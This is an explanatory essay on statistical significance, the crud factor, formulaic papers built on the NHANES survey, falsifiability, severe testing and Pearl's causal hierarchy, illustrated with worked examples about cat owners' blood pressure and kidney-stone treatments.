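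Whether a test detects these correlations depends on the sample size. A correlation is significant at 0.05 if it is larger than roughly 2/√n, where n is the number of people. With 100 people it has to exceed 0.2, but with 57,000 it only has to exceed about 0.008. The statistician Joseph Berkson had argued by 1938 that if we know in advance that a test on a large enough sample will reject the null hypothesis, there is no point in running it on a small one.

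This complicates the prior-odds calculation, which assumes that if a hypothesis is false, the true correlation is exactly zero. In the British data, chance would account for at most 228 of the 2,447 significant correlations, so more than 90% were probably real, and no theory was needed to find them. But if more than half of all pairs of characteristics are correlated, we learn little from finding that a particular pair is.

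It also means a theory gets little credit for predicting a correlation. In a sample so large that everything is significant, a worthless theory that predicts only the direction of a difference will be right half the time. A correct prediction therefore multiplies the odds that a theory is true by at most 2, not 16. This is why Meehl thought better data made theories easier to confirm in psychology but harder to confirm in physics.

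The psychologists Amy Orben and Daniël Lakens (2020) warned in *Crud (Re)Defined* that researchers had started using the crud factor to dismiss small effects they didn't like. Meehl thought such correlations were real and had real causes, though usually not the ones in the researcher's theory. Orben and Lakens added that in most fields nobody knows how strong the background correlations are, and that their strength probably depends on what people measure and how. A critic who says that a correlation of 0.08 is just crud should therefore show that unrelated measures in similar data are correlated about as strongly. Davey Smith and colleagues provide that comparison for older British women, but their median correlation of 0.08 may not apply to teenagers' answers about screen time.

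### The flood of papers from one survey

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews, examines and takes blood from about 10,000 Americans in each two-year cycle. Anyone can download the results and use free software to load them into a statistics program. The latest cycle has more than 700 variables, which form about 245,000 possible pairs.

In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) looked for papers that used NHANES to link one predictor to one health condition. They found 341 papers in 147 journals. The count averaged 4 a year from 2014 to 2021, then rose to 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. They suspect that some came from paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of mass-produced papers, and that AI tools sped up the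 work, although they do not accuse any particular paper.

Depression was the most common condition, with 28 papers linking it to factors ranging from dental health to blood cadmium. Each paper reported a significant result without correcting for the others. Suchak and colleagues applied a correction that limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. Only 13 of the 28 results remained significant after the correction.

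That result depends on the method they chose. The usual procedure, devised by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th of m with 0.05 × k/m. It would have kept all 28 associations, because even the largest p-value was below 0.05. Suchak and colleagues used a stricter version that allows for any kind of dependence between the tests, with thresholds about a quarter as high. But they counted only the 28 published associations, and nobody knows how many others people tried and did not publish.

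The p-values look suspicious. Thirteen of the 28 lay between 0.02 and 0.05, but we would expect about four in that range if all the associations were real and the studies had 80% power.

Some papers also showed signs of flexible analysis. Of 14 papers on one index of inflammation, only 4 used all the years of data available. Two of the 14 linked the index to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data existed for 1999 to 2020. Suchak and colleagues complain that authors often gave no reasons for such choices, though there may be good ones.

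Some of the findings are probably true but misleading. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) describes three NHANES papers that linked depression to low vitamin D. A fourth paper, by Diaz-Amaya and colleagues, found that the association disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and for whether people could afford enough food. The three simpler papers had 30 citations between them, and the more careful one had 2.

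Maupin and colleagues also found 411 papers that tested the same predictor against the same outcome in the same survey as another paper. There were 12 such papers in 2022 and 198 in 2024. Six papers in a single year linked the same diet and lifestyle score to kidney disease. Because they all used the same survey, a sampling error could have produced the same false result in all six, so they don't count as independent replications.

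*Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) found signs that paper mills had exploited nine health datasets, including NHANES. Researchers published 23,005 papers using these datasets in 2025, about twice as many as expected from the earlier trend.

### What journals have done

In July 2025 the *Journal of Global Health* introduced a compulsory checklist, set out in *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* (Rudan, Song and colleagues, 2025). Researchers who use open datasets have to list their own similar papers from the past three years, cite other people's work on the same question, and explain how they dealt with multiple testing and whether they used AI. The publisher PLOS tightened its standards because it was receiving studies without "a legitimate research question". Ide and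 Nakayama (2026) report in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* that PLOS and Frontiers, another large publisher, no longer consider studies based on NHANES alone. Maupin and colleagues suspect that such measures may have diverted weak papers instead of reducing their number. The US National Center for Health Statistics, which runs the survey, responded in January 2026 that the data would stay public. It published advice on analysing the data correctly, but said the advice did not cover how to choose a valid research question (NCHS, 2026).

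Several critics think the root of the problem is the lack of a hypothesis. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science*, a 2025 editorial, complained that people simply correlate a matrix of variables and look for significance. *Setting the standard for high-quality studies using open health datasets* advises researchers to start with a question grounded in biological or social theory before choosing a dataset.

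Requiring researchers to state a hypothesis would not stop a paper mill, because a chatbot can write a plausible rationale for almost any pair of variables in seconds. Maupin and colleagues used chatbots to turn published NHANES papers into superficially new ones in about two hours each. Registering the question before seeing the data helps more, but only if somebody checks the paper against it. UK Biobank, a British health database, publishes the aims of each approved project. *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices* (Maupin, Spick and Geifman, 2025) audited 321 papers on topics popular with paper mills and found that 25% had drifted substantially from those aims.

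Suchak and colleagues mostly recommend broader analysis, using all the years of data unless there is a reason not to and examining many predictors together. If a researcher tests all 700 variables against depression, reports every result and corrects for 700 tests, readers can tell how often chance would have produced what she found. They can do so even though she has less of a theory than someone who writes a paper on depression and cadmium.

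### Checking a finding without a theory

Researchers can confirm a doubtful correlation without explaining it. Suppose that 1% of the 4,950 pairs above, about 50, are really correlated. Testing each pair once at the 0.05 level with 80% power gives about 40 true findings and 245 false ones. A Bonferroni correction removes practically all the false findings, but it also reduces power to about 5%, leaving only two or three true ones.

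Retesting on fresh data works better. If the researchers retest their roughly 285 findings on a new sample of the same size, about 32 true and 12 false ones will pass again. A third sample will leave about 25 true findings and probably no more than one false one. Each success multiplies the odds that a finding is true by 16, just as it would for a hypothesis from a theory. The retest must use different people and an analysis fixed beforehand. Austin and colleagues could discard most of their star-sign associations because they had set aside half the population of Ontario before they started looking.

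For a study that compares many subgroups, Gelman recommends a multilevel model, which estimates all the differences together and pulls each estimate towards zero, more strongly if it is noisier. If true differences between subgroups are typically about 1 mmHg in size and the standard error is 2 mmHg, the model shrinks an estimate of 4 mmHg to 0.8 mmHg. With enough subgroups, researchers can estimate the typical size of the true differences from the data.

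To judge whether a difference is trivial, researchers have to report its size and uncertainty, and somebody has to decide what size matters. The correlation coefficient is a poor guide to whether a difference is trivial. In a trial of about 22,000 American doctors in the 1980s, the correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack was only 0.03, but 104 doctors in the aspirin group had heart attacks, compared with 189 in the placebo group. For the cat owners, a difference of 0.2 mmHg would be too small to matter, however small the p-value. If survey after survey found a difference of 5 mmHg, chance would not credibly explain it, and doctors would have reason to ask why cat owners were healthier.

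## When does a prediction put a model to the test?

A researcher can learn from a causal model without having proved it. She assumes the model is true, works out which observations would contradict it, and looks for them. If she finds one, something she assumed is false. If she finds none, the model has passed the test but is still unproven. For example, someone who assumes it rained last night can predict that the street will be wet. A dry street would refute the assumption, but a wet one might be due to a burst pipe.

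Popper (1962), in *Science*, traced his interest in such tests to Vienna in 1919, when he did social work with the psychologist Alfred Adler. He once described a child's case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, and Adler explained it at once without having seen the child. Popper came to think that any behaviour would fit the theory. It could say that a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life to save the child both feel inferior, and that the first needs to prove he dares to commit a crime and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue.

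In the same year, astronomers photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse to test Albert Einstein's theory of gravity. The theory predicted that the sun would bend passing starlight, making the stars appear slightly out of place. Popper wrote that the theory would have been refuted if the photographs had shown that this shift was definitely absent. He concluded that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would refute it, a property he called falsifiability. He also held that a successful prediction supports a theory only if it was risky, meaning that people who did not know the theory would have expected something else, and that researchers have to agree beforehand on what would count as a refutation. Popper still saw some value in unfalsifiable ideas, since nearly all scientific theories had begun as myths.

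He added in a footnote that about half of the predicted shift also follows from Newton's physics, if light consists of particles. To tell Einstein's theory from Newton's, an astronomer therefore had to predict how far the stars would shift, not only that they would.

### Better data, easier tests

Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, pointed out that better data make it harder for a theory to pass a test in physics but easier in psychology. A physicist's theory usually predicts a value, and the more precisely she measures, the closer the result has to be to that value for the theory to pass. A psychologist's theory usually predicts only that one group will score higher than another, not by how much, and in a large enough study even a worthless theory will get that right half the time. Meehl compared this to a theory of the weather that successfully predicts rain on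 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

Suppose that the true correlations in some field are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. One worthless theory predicts a correlation of 0.20, and passes if the observed correlation does not differ significantly from that. Another predicts a positive correlation, and passes if the observed one is significantly above zero. Their chances of passing are roughly these:

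| People in the sample | Predicts 0.20 | Predicts a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 48% |

Meehl thought his argument also applied to randomized experiments, though less strongly. He was confident that in a large enough sample, people who had not eaten for ten hours would name colours at a different speed from people who had just eaten, because hunger makes people more alert. He may have gone too far, because in Davey Smith and colleagues' study of British women, randomly inherited genetic variants were correlated with other characteristics hardly more often than chance would predict.

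In a January 2026 blog post, *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and . . .*, Gelman admitted that he had read the paper several times without noticing its main point. Gelman, who trained in physics, had assumed that researchers test the model they are interested in, expecting it to fail eventually so that they can build a better one. A psychologist who rejects the hypothesis of no difference has rejected a model that nobody believed. In Gelman's view, she has learned only that she has enough data to estimate a bigger model.

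One remedy would be for psychologists to predict numbers too. *Predicted as observed* (2022), an article in *Frontiers in Psychology*, argues that only a prediction that specifies a size can be compared properly with an observation. Gelman rejects this remedy because he thinks precise models of human behaviour, such as prospect theory (a model of how people choose between risky options), are gross oversimplifications that nobody expects to fit. He would rather build the best model available, accept that it is imperfect, and gather data until he can improve it. Meehl took a similar position in 1967, when he called it unrealistic to construct numerical theories prematurely. Gelman's own models do produce numbers, and he differs from the physicist mainly in expecting from the start that they will be wrong.

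A commenter on Gelman's post objected that directional predictions can fail too. If a theory predicts a positive correlation and the true one is negative, more data make researchers more likely to discover the error. The commenter argued that a prediction tests a theory to the extent that it rules out results people would otherwise have thought likely. This is a good amendment to Meehl's argument. A correct directional prediction can at most double the odds on a theory if both directions were equally likely beforehand, but it can multiply them by 20 if everyone else gave the predicted direction a 5% chance. Someone whose theory predicted that beta-carotene would increase lung cancer in smokers, when most researchers hoped for the opposite, would have taken a real risk without predicting a specific number.

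### A model that predicts a number

Model A from the cat survey makes a numerical prediction if we add the sizes of the effects. Let X be the time a person spends with cats, M a calmness score, and Y a blood pressure score on which higher means healthier. All three are in standard deviations. Suppose earlier experiments showed that raising X by 1 raises M by 0.5 on average, and that raising M by 1 raises Y by 0.4:

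```
Model A:   X  —0.5→  M  —0.4→  Y
```

If X affects Y only through M, and there are no confounders, then raising X by 1 raises Y by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Because the variables are measured in standard deviations, 0.20 is also the correlation that Model A predicts between X and Y. If we knew only that X and M have a correlation of 0.5, and M and Y one of 0.4, the correlation between X and Y could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.99, so the prediction excludes a wide range of possible results.

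Now suppose researchers survey 1,000 people. If Model A is true, the observed correlation will be between 0.14 and 0.26 about 95% of the time. They find 0.35, which is about five standard errors too high. That would happen by chance in fewer than one sample in a million, so they can reject the model as it stands. A psychologist who had predicted only a positive correlation would have counted the same result as a success.

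The researchers also have new explanations to test. Cats may improve blood pressure in a second way that does not involve calmness, with an effect of 0.15, or a confounder, such as income, may account for the difference.

It would be odd if the psychologist came out of this looking better than the researchers who stuck their necks out. In 1990 Meehl proposed an index, which *Predicted as observed* reproduces, that rewards a theory for both closeness and precision:

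corroboration = (1 − D/S) × (1 − I/S).

S is the width of the range of results expected whether or not the theory is true, I is the width of the range the theory allows, and D is how far the result falls outside the theory's range. If correlations in the field run from −0.5 to 0.5, S is 1. Model A allows a single value and misses by 0.15, so it scores 0.85. The vague prediction allows half the range, which includes the result, so it scores 0.5. The index overrates precise guesses, though. If the results were spread evenly over the range, somebody who always guessed 0.20 for no reason would score 0.71 on average. A score of 0.85 therefore means little until a theory has made many predictions.

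Suppose instead that the survey had found a correlation of exactly 0.20. Model A would have passed a test it could easily have failed. But Model B, in which calmness affects both of the other variables, would have passed too:

```
Model B:   X  ←0.5—  M  —0.4→  Y
```

Here the correlation between X and Y is again 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the other two correlations are the same as in Model A. No survey of these three variables, however large, could distinguish the models, so researchers would still have to give people cats and see what happened.

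### What does a failed prediction refute?

The researchers who found 0.35 could also keep Model A and blame a background assumption. They had assumed that people report their time with cats accurately, and that the volunteers in the earlier experiments resembled the people in the survey. If either assumption is wrong, Model A may still be right.

In the early twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that a physicist always derives a prediction from a hypothesis together with a whole group of theories, including those behind her instruments. If the prediction fails, she knows that something in the group is wrong, but not which part. She has to work out the fault as a doctor does, from the symptoms of the whole body, because she cannot take out the parts and inspect them one by one as a watchmaker can.

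Duhem's best example is Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. Newton's system implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found that it travels more slowly in water. Many physicists concluded that light does not consist of projectiles. Duhem replied that the fault might lie in Newton's assumptions about how water attracts and repels the projectiles, and that physicists could probably have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had thought it worth the effort. Physicists did later accept particles of light, though these differ from the ones Newton proposed.

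The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument from physics to all knowledge, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine problem. It means that a failed prediction cannot refute a model by logic alone. Popper knew that people can always rescue a theory by changing an assumption afterwards, but he thought that doing so lowers the theory's scientific status. Meehl described this practice in psychology. When an experiment fails, the researcher blames an assumption, such as that the procedure made people anxious. His next experiment tests that assumption but relies on another doubtful one, and so on. Meehl wrote that a researcher can build a career this way without refuting or supporting any part of the theory.

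Some rescues turn out to be right, however. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it had to be. Astronomers found Neptune close to that spot in 1846. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, but nobody ever found the planet he proposed.

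The philosopher Imre Lakatos built his account of science on cases like these. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, he argued that if Popper had asked Newtonians what would make them give up their theory, some would have been as baffled as any Marxist. In his account, scientists work within research programmes. Each programme has a hard core that they refuse to give up, such as Newton's laws, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they change when predictions fail. Every programme has results it can't explain. A good one also predicts new facts, and some of those predictions succeed, while scientists in a degenerating one only adjust it to fit known facts. Lakatos's favourite success was the return of Halley's comet, which he said Edmond Halley had predicted to the minute. Halley actually gave only an approximate date, but most people were surprised that a comet would return at all.

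By this standard, the researchers with the correlation of 0.35 may rescue Model A if the rescue has consequences they can check. Suppose they say that cheerful people exaggerate their time with cats and also relax more during blood pressure readings. They can then predict that the correlation will fall to 0.20 if they record people's time with cats by camera. The rescue is justified if the correlation does fall, but if they never test it, they have only explained away a failure. The psychologist Mark Rubin made a similar argument in 2026 about studies that fail to replicate. He thinks researchers may blame a difference between the original study and the repetition, as long as somebody can test whether the difference matters.

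Lakatos set no deadline for giving up on a research programme. He wrote that a young programme may need decades before it succeeds, and that it is not dishonest to stay with a degenerating one. This makes his standard better for judging the past than for deciding when to give up. Meehl's later advice was more practical. As summarized in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (ohexel, 2025), it was that a theory deserves defending after a failure if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions that came true. Newton's theory had many such successes when Uranus was found to depart from its predicted orbit, while Model A has none.

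### How hard was the test?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo starts from the test instead of the theory. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2025) holds that data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and would probably have agreed with it less well if it were false. She calls the probability in the second condition severity.

One result can test some claims more severely than others. In the sample of 1,000 people with a correlation of 0.20, the claim that the true correlation is above 0.10 has passed a severe test, because a true correlation of 0.10 would give a result below 0.20 about 99.9% of the time. The claim that the true correlation is above 0.18 has not, because a true correlation of 0.18 would give a result below 0.20 only 74% of the time. The claim that cats calm people has hardly been tested, because the data would have looked the same if Model B were true instead. Mayo says that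 a significant result does not by itself mean that a scientific theory has passed a severe test.

Her approach also corrects a mistake about refutation. Meehl complained in 1978 about researchers who count a success in favour of their theory but will not necessarily abandon it after a failure, which he compared to playing heads I win, tails you lose. *Heads I win, tails you lose*, a post on Mayo's blog, replies that this can be reasonable if the test had little chance of detecting the effect. Even in 1919, astronomers who saw no shift in the stars would rightly have blamed the difficulty of measuring it.

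A successful prediction can support a hypothesis much more strongly than a failed one counts against it. Suppose that the true correlation is either 0.20 or zero, and that a survey of 50 people looks for a significant positive result. The survey has about a 28% chance of finding one if the correlation is 0.20, and a 2.5% chance if it is zero. A success therefore multiplies the odds in favour of 0.20 by about 11, while a failure reduces them by only about a quarter. Researchers who rely on this argument have to publish their failures, because repeated failures soon reduce the odds substantially.

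### Does it matter who predicted what, and when?

After finding 0.35, the researchers could add a direct effect of cats on blood pressure to Model A and choose its size so that the model fits. Philosophers call this accommodation, as opposed to prediction. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it. In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Maher (1988) lists Leibniz, Whewell, Duhem and Popper among its supporters.

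In Maher's example, somebody tosses a coin 99 times. One person watches the tosses, writes down the results, and then predicts the hundredth. Another writes down all 100 results in advance, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. Both have the same list, but almost everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss, because she evidently has some way of knowing what the coin will do.

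In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, John Worrall denies that the order of events matters in itself and argues that Maher has found no scientifically important way in which it does. Worrall thinks the strength of the evidence depends on whether the scientist used the data to construct the theory. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the orbit of Mercury turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, and in 1915 Einstein's theory gave the right figure without any adjustment to fit it. The data were strong evidence for Einstein's theory although they were more than fifty years old. Worrall's view also fits the coin example, since the person who predicted the tosses could not have copied the results.

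In the cat example, Model A could have failed because earlier experiments had fixed the sizes of its effects. If the researchers instead estimate all the effects from the survey and add a direct one, they have three adjustable numbers and three correlations to match, so the model will fit almost any result and its fit is no evidence for it. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that the real problem with accommodation is overfitting, which happens when a model has so much freedom that it matches the accidents of one sample and then predicts badly. If researchers guard against that, for example by penalizing models for each adjustable number, accommodation may be as good as prediction. According to Heather Douglas and P. D. Magnus in *State of the field*, most predictivists now accept that accommodated evidence gives a theory some support,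 and claim only that predicted evidence gives more.

Some statisticians go further and hold that the origin of a hypothesis is irrelevant. They accept the likelihood principle, by which the data affect the choice between two hypotheses only through how probable each hypothesis makes them. Mayo objects that one can always invent a hypothesis afterwards that makes the observed result certain. If a coin is tossed 100 times, for example, the resulting sequence has a probability of 1 under the hypothesis that fate had fixed it, but only 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ if the coin is fair. A Bayesian can answer that there were 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so the hypothesis that fate had chosen this one deserved at most a tiny probability before the tosses. This answer works well for coins but less well for a survey, because few researchers, and no readers, could list all the models the researchers would have been willing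 to propose.

Preregistration partly solves that problem. Researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they see the data, which follows Popper's demand that they agree beforehand on what would refute a theory. Mayo values it because it stops people from raising the chance of a false finding unnoticed. In a passage that Rubin quotes, Brian Nosek and colleagues claimed in 2018 that preregistration can in principle draw a "bright line" between predicting a result and explaining it afterward.

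Rubin and Chris Donkin argue that researchers who have registered a plan become committed to it, and may neglect explanations that occur to them later and fit the results better. Rubin also thinks that people can often criticize a method more effectively once they know the results, because an unexpected result may reveal an assumption nobody had noticed. These are good reasons to let researchers depart from a plan, but they can still publish the original so that readers can see what changed. A worse limitation of registration is that a registered prediction may have almost no chance of failing. Meehl would not be impressed, for example, by a registered prediction that two variables will be correlated in a sample of 50,000 people.

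### Risky predictions without causes

Popper's criterion requires only that a theory could conflict with some possible observation, so a theory can meet it by describing a purely statistical regularity, without mentioning causes. Suppose several surveys have found that cat owners' blood pressure is about 5 mmHg lower than other people's. Researchers might then predict that the difference in the next survey of 10,000 people will be between 4 and 6 mmHg. Even if they have no idea why the difference exists, their prediction rules out nearly every result that someone who hadn't seen the earlier surveys would expect.

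Physics has a more impressive example. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the wavelengths of the four visible lines in the spectrum of hydrogen. In nanometres, it is

λ = 364.56 × m² / (m² − 4), with m = 3, 4, 5 and 6.

Balmer could not explain why his formula worked. But setting m to 7 gives a fifth line at 397.0 nanometres, and he learned that astronomers had already measured one there. Since he had not used that line to find the formula, Worrall could count it as a successful prediction. Niels Bohr explained the formula in 1913 with his model of the atom.

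Lakatos would have judged the cat example more harshly. He wrote that a single black swan can refute "all swans are white", but that such trivial trial and error is not science. He objected to isolated generalizations because they do not lead to new facts, not because they leave out causes, so his objection does not apply to Balmer's formula, which did lead to new facts.

Popper also thought that a theory is better the more it forbids, which favours causal models. The regularity about cat owners forbids certain results in future surveys. Model A, once its effects are specified, forbids those results and also rules out people's blood pressure staying the same when researchers give them cats. If Model A passes that experiment, it is the better theory by Popper's standard, but the regularity was already scientific without it.

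## Can data alone show what causes what?

Suppose a machine displays two digits, X and Y, once a minute. In a long record the digits always match, with both 0 about half the time and both 1 the other half. Here are two ways the machine could work:

```
Copying model:       fair coin  →  X  →  Y

Hidden-coin model:   X  ←  fair coin  →  Y
```

In the copying model, a coin toss sets X, and Y copies X. In the hidden-coin model, X and Y both copy a hidden coin. The models give every possible record the same probability, so no amount of watching could tell them apart. But if somebody opens the machine and sets X to 1, Y will always be 1 in the copying model and only half the time in the hidden-coin model. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 1 in both models, while P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 1 in the copying model and 0.5 in the hidden-coin model.

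This is the problem of the cat survey without any noise or sampling error, so more data would not help.

### One table, two right answers

In real data, the choice of causal model can decide which treatment doctors should use. A British study of 1986 compared open surgery for kidney stones with a newer method that removes them through a small puncture:

| Patients cured | Open surgery | Puncture |
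|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Surgery did better on small stones and on large ones, but worse overall. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It happened because surgeons operated mostly on large stones, which are harder to cure. Stone size is therefore a confounder, and the fair comparison is between patients with stones of the same size. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the formula for a confounder Z:

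P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z), summed over the values z.

Since 51% of all the patients had small stones, the estimated cure rate if everyone had surgery is 0.51 × 93% + 0.49 × 73% = 83%. If everyone had the puncture, it is 78%.

Suppose the same numbers came from a different study, in which the columns are two drugs, A and B, that doctors assigned to heart patients by tossing a coin. The rows are the patients' blood pressure a week later, normal in the top row and high in the middle one. Drug B brought blood pressure down to normal in 270 of 350 patients, and drug A in only 87. If lowering blood pressure is part of how drug B works, comparing patients who ended up with the same blood pressure hides some of its benefit. The bottom row is now the right one to use, and it shows that drug B is better.

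The same counts support opposite advice, so a researcher cannot tell from the counts alone which rows to use. The researcher has to know whether Z affects the treatment or the treatment affects Z. Pearl adds that no one can use data on the three variables to test the assumption that Z, and nothing else, affects both the treatment and the outcome.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, and holds that answering a question at one level takes information from that level or a higher one:

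- Association, P(y | x): how likely is a patient to survive if we see that she took the drug?
- Intervention, P(y | do(x)): how likely would patients be to survive if we gave them all the drug?
- Counterfactual, P(yₓ | x′, y′): how likely is it that a patient who did not take the drug and died would have survived if she had taken it?

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses an imaginary drug to show how far the answers can differ. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly to people with high blood pressure, all of whom are resistant in this example, so 86% of resistant patients get it and only 10% of the others do.

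Among patients who took the drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if everyone had taken it, only 25% would have survived, compared with 40% if nobody had. Of the untreated patients who died, only about 2% would have lived if they had taken it.

An experiment could reveal the 25% and the 40%, but experiments cannot always answer counterfactual questions. Suppose that in a trial, half the treated patients survive, and so do half the untreated patients. The treatment might do nothing, or it might save half the patients, who would have died without it, and kill the other half, who would have lived. The trial gives the same result in both cases, so it cannot show whether a patient who took the treatment and died would have lived without it.

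A philosopher reviewing Pearl's *The Book of Why* for Boston Review objected that nobody can think about interventions without also thinking about counterfactuals. If you know that dropping a lamp on a stone floor would shatter it, and you don't drop it, you know that it would have shattered if you had. This inference works for the lamp because lamps dropped on stone practically always break, but it doesn't work for a treatment whose effect varies between patients in a way that the trial cannot detect.

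### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues turned Pearl's three levels into a theorem. They define a structural causal model as a set of observed variables V, a set of background variables U, a function for each observed variable that computes it from its causes, and a probability distribution over U. An intervention replaces one of the functions with a constant. Write M ~ᵢ M′ if two models give the same answer to every question at level i. Level j then collapses to a lower level i, for a true model M*, if

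M* ~ᵢ M implies M* ~ⱼ M, for every model M with the same observed variables.

When a level collapses, the answers at the lower level settle all the answers at the higher one. The theorem is that the models for which any level collapses form a set of measure zero. Measure generalizes length and volume, and a set can have measure zero without being empty. If you pick a number between 0 and 1 at random, the probability of getting exactly ½ is zero, although ½ is one of the numbers. Likewise, if you draw a causal model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that any of its levels collapses is zero. This is the sense in which the levels "almost always" stay separate.

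The exceptions may still matter, because mechanisms in nature are not drawn at random, and exact, deterministic ones are common in machines and in physics. The copying model is one exception. Once experiments show that Y always takes the value somebody gives X, every counterfactual about them has an answer. But the exceptions only concern the step from experiments to counterfactuals. In any model with two or more variables, observations leave some questions about interventions unanswered. If some variables affect others, a rival model can produce the same probabilities with a single hidden cause that sets them all, like the hidden coin. If none affects another, a rival model can add an effect without changing the observations.

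Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, reached a similar result without a measure. They treat all possible sets of experimental results as points in a space, and prove that the points at which experiments settle every counterfactual form a *meager* set. A meager set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets, and a set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region that doesn't overlap it. The open sets in this space are exactly the hypotheses that data can verify, meaning that some test has a limited rate of false alarms and is certain to detect the truth in the long run. A meager set contains no open region, so even with unlimited data from every conceivable experiment, no one could verify an assumption strong enough to derive all counterfactuals from experiments. The corresponding set for deriving the effects of interventions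 from observations is empty.

In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits in which ink colour tracked the size of the digit, so a network could get the right answer from either shape or colour. The networks made no mistakes on new images of the same kind, but when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels in 26% of cases, the same rate at which colour-based labels differed from them. More images of the original kind would not have exposed this problem.

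The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summed up the idea in 1989 as "no causes in, no causes out". Pearl, in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, thinks her slogan also applies to vocabulary. "Surgeons operate because the stone is large" means more than that surgery and large stones occur together, and no statement about the probabilities of observations can express the extra meaning.

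So Claim 2 is true if "data alone" means observations without any causal assumptions. But Cartwright's slogan leaves open how much we have to assume. The assumptions could be a specific model, such as Model A, or something much more general.

### Finding arrows without a model

Bareinboim and colleagues deny that their theorem makes it impossible to learn causes from observations. The philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines described methods for learning causes this way, with only general assumptions, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993). Researchers now call this causal discovery, and much of it relies on variables with two independent causes.

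Suppose a car fails to start if its battery is dead or its tank is empty, and that each happens to 10% of cars, independently. Among all cars, knowing about the tank tells you nothing about the battery. Among cars that won't start, about 53% have a dead battery, but if one of them has fuel, its battery must be dead. The battery and the tank are therefore unrelated overall, but related among cars that won't start. Compare the other ways of connecting them through starting:

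```
battery  →  starting  →  tank
battery  ←  starting  ←  tank
battery  ←  starting  →  tank
```

All three would produce the reverse pattern, in which the battery and the tank are related overall but unrelated among cars that won't start. Only battery → starting ← tank fits the records, so a program with no other information about cars could infer that both arrows point towards starting.

The same method could separate Models A and B, which no survey of their three variables could do. The researchers would need a fourth variable, such as whether people are allergic to cats:

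```
Model A:   allergy  →  cat ownership  →  calmness  →  lower blood pressure

Model B:   allergy  →  cat ownership  ←  calmness  →  lower blood pressure
```

In Model A, allergic people own fewer cats and are therefore less calm on average, while in Model B they are as calm as everybody else. The researchers could find out which model is true by comparing how calm people with and without allergies are, without running an experiment.

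They would have to make some assumptions, however. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, discuss the usual ones:

- The Markov condition: once we know a variable's direct causes, the only other variables that tell us anything more about it are its effects and what we learn through them.
- Causal sufficiency: the measured variables have no unmeasured common causes.
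- Faithfulness: if two variables are unrelated in the data, it is because of how the arrows run, and not because different effects happen to cancel out.

None of these is about cats, calmness or blood pressure, but any of them can be false. If some gene made people both calm and allergic to cats, allergic people could be as calm as everyone else even though cats calm people. A good thermostat violates faithfulness, because cold weather cools a house but also turns the heating on, so the indoor and outdoor temperatures may be unrelated. Living bodies regulate themselves similarly. Kugler and colleagues point out that faithfulness is untestable. Its defenders reply that if the strengths of effects came from a smooth distribution, the probability of the effects cancelling exactly would be zero. This is the same kind of "almost always" as in the hierarchy theorem, but it is less reassuring here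 because thermostats and bodies did not get their settings at random.

A more practical difficulty is that the method depends on finding unrelated variables. Data can reveal a relationship between two variables but can never prove that there is none, and Meehl found that practically everything in his survey of Minnesota students was correlated. A program may miss weak relationships in a small sample, or find hardly any unrelated variables in a large one.

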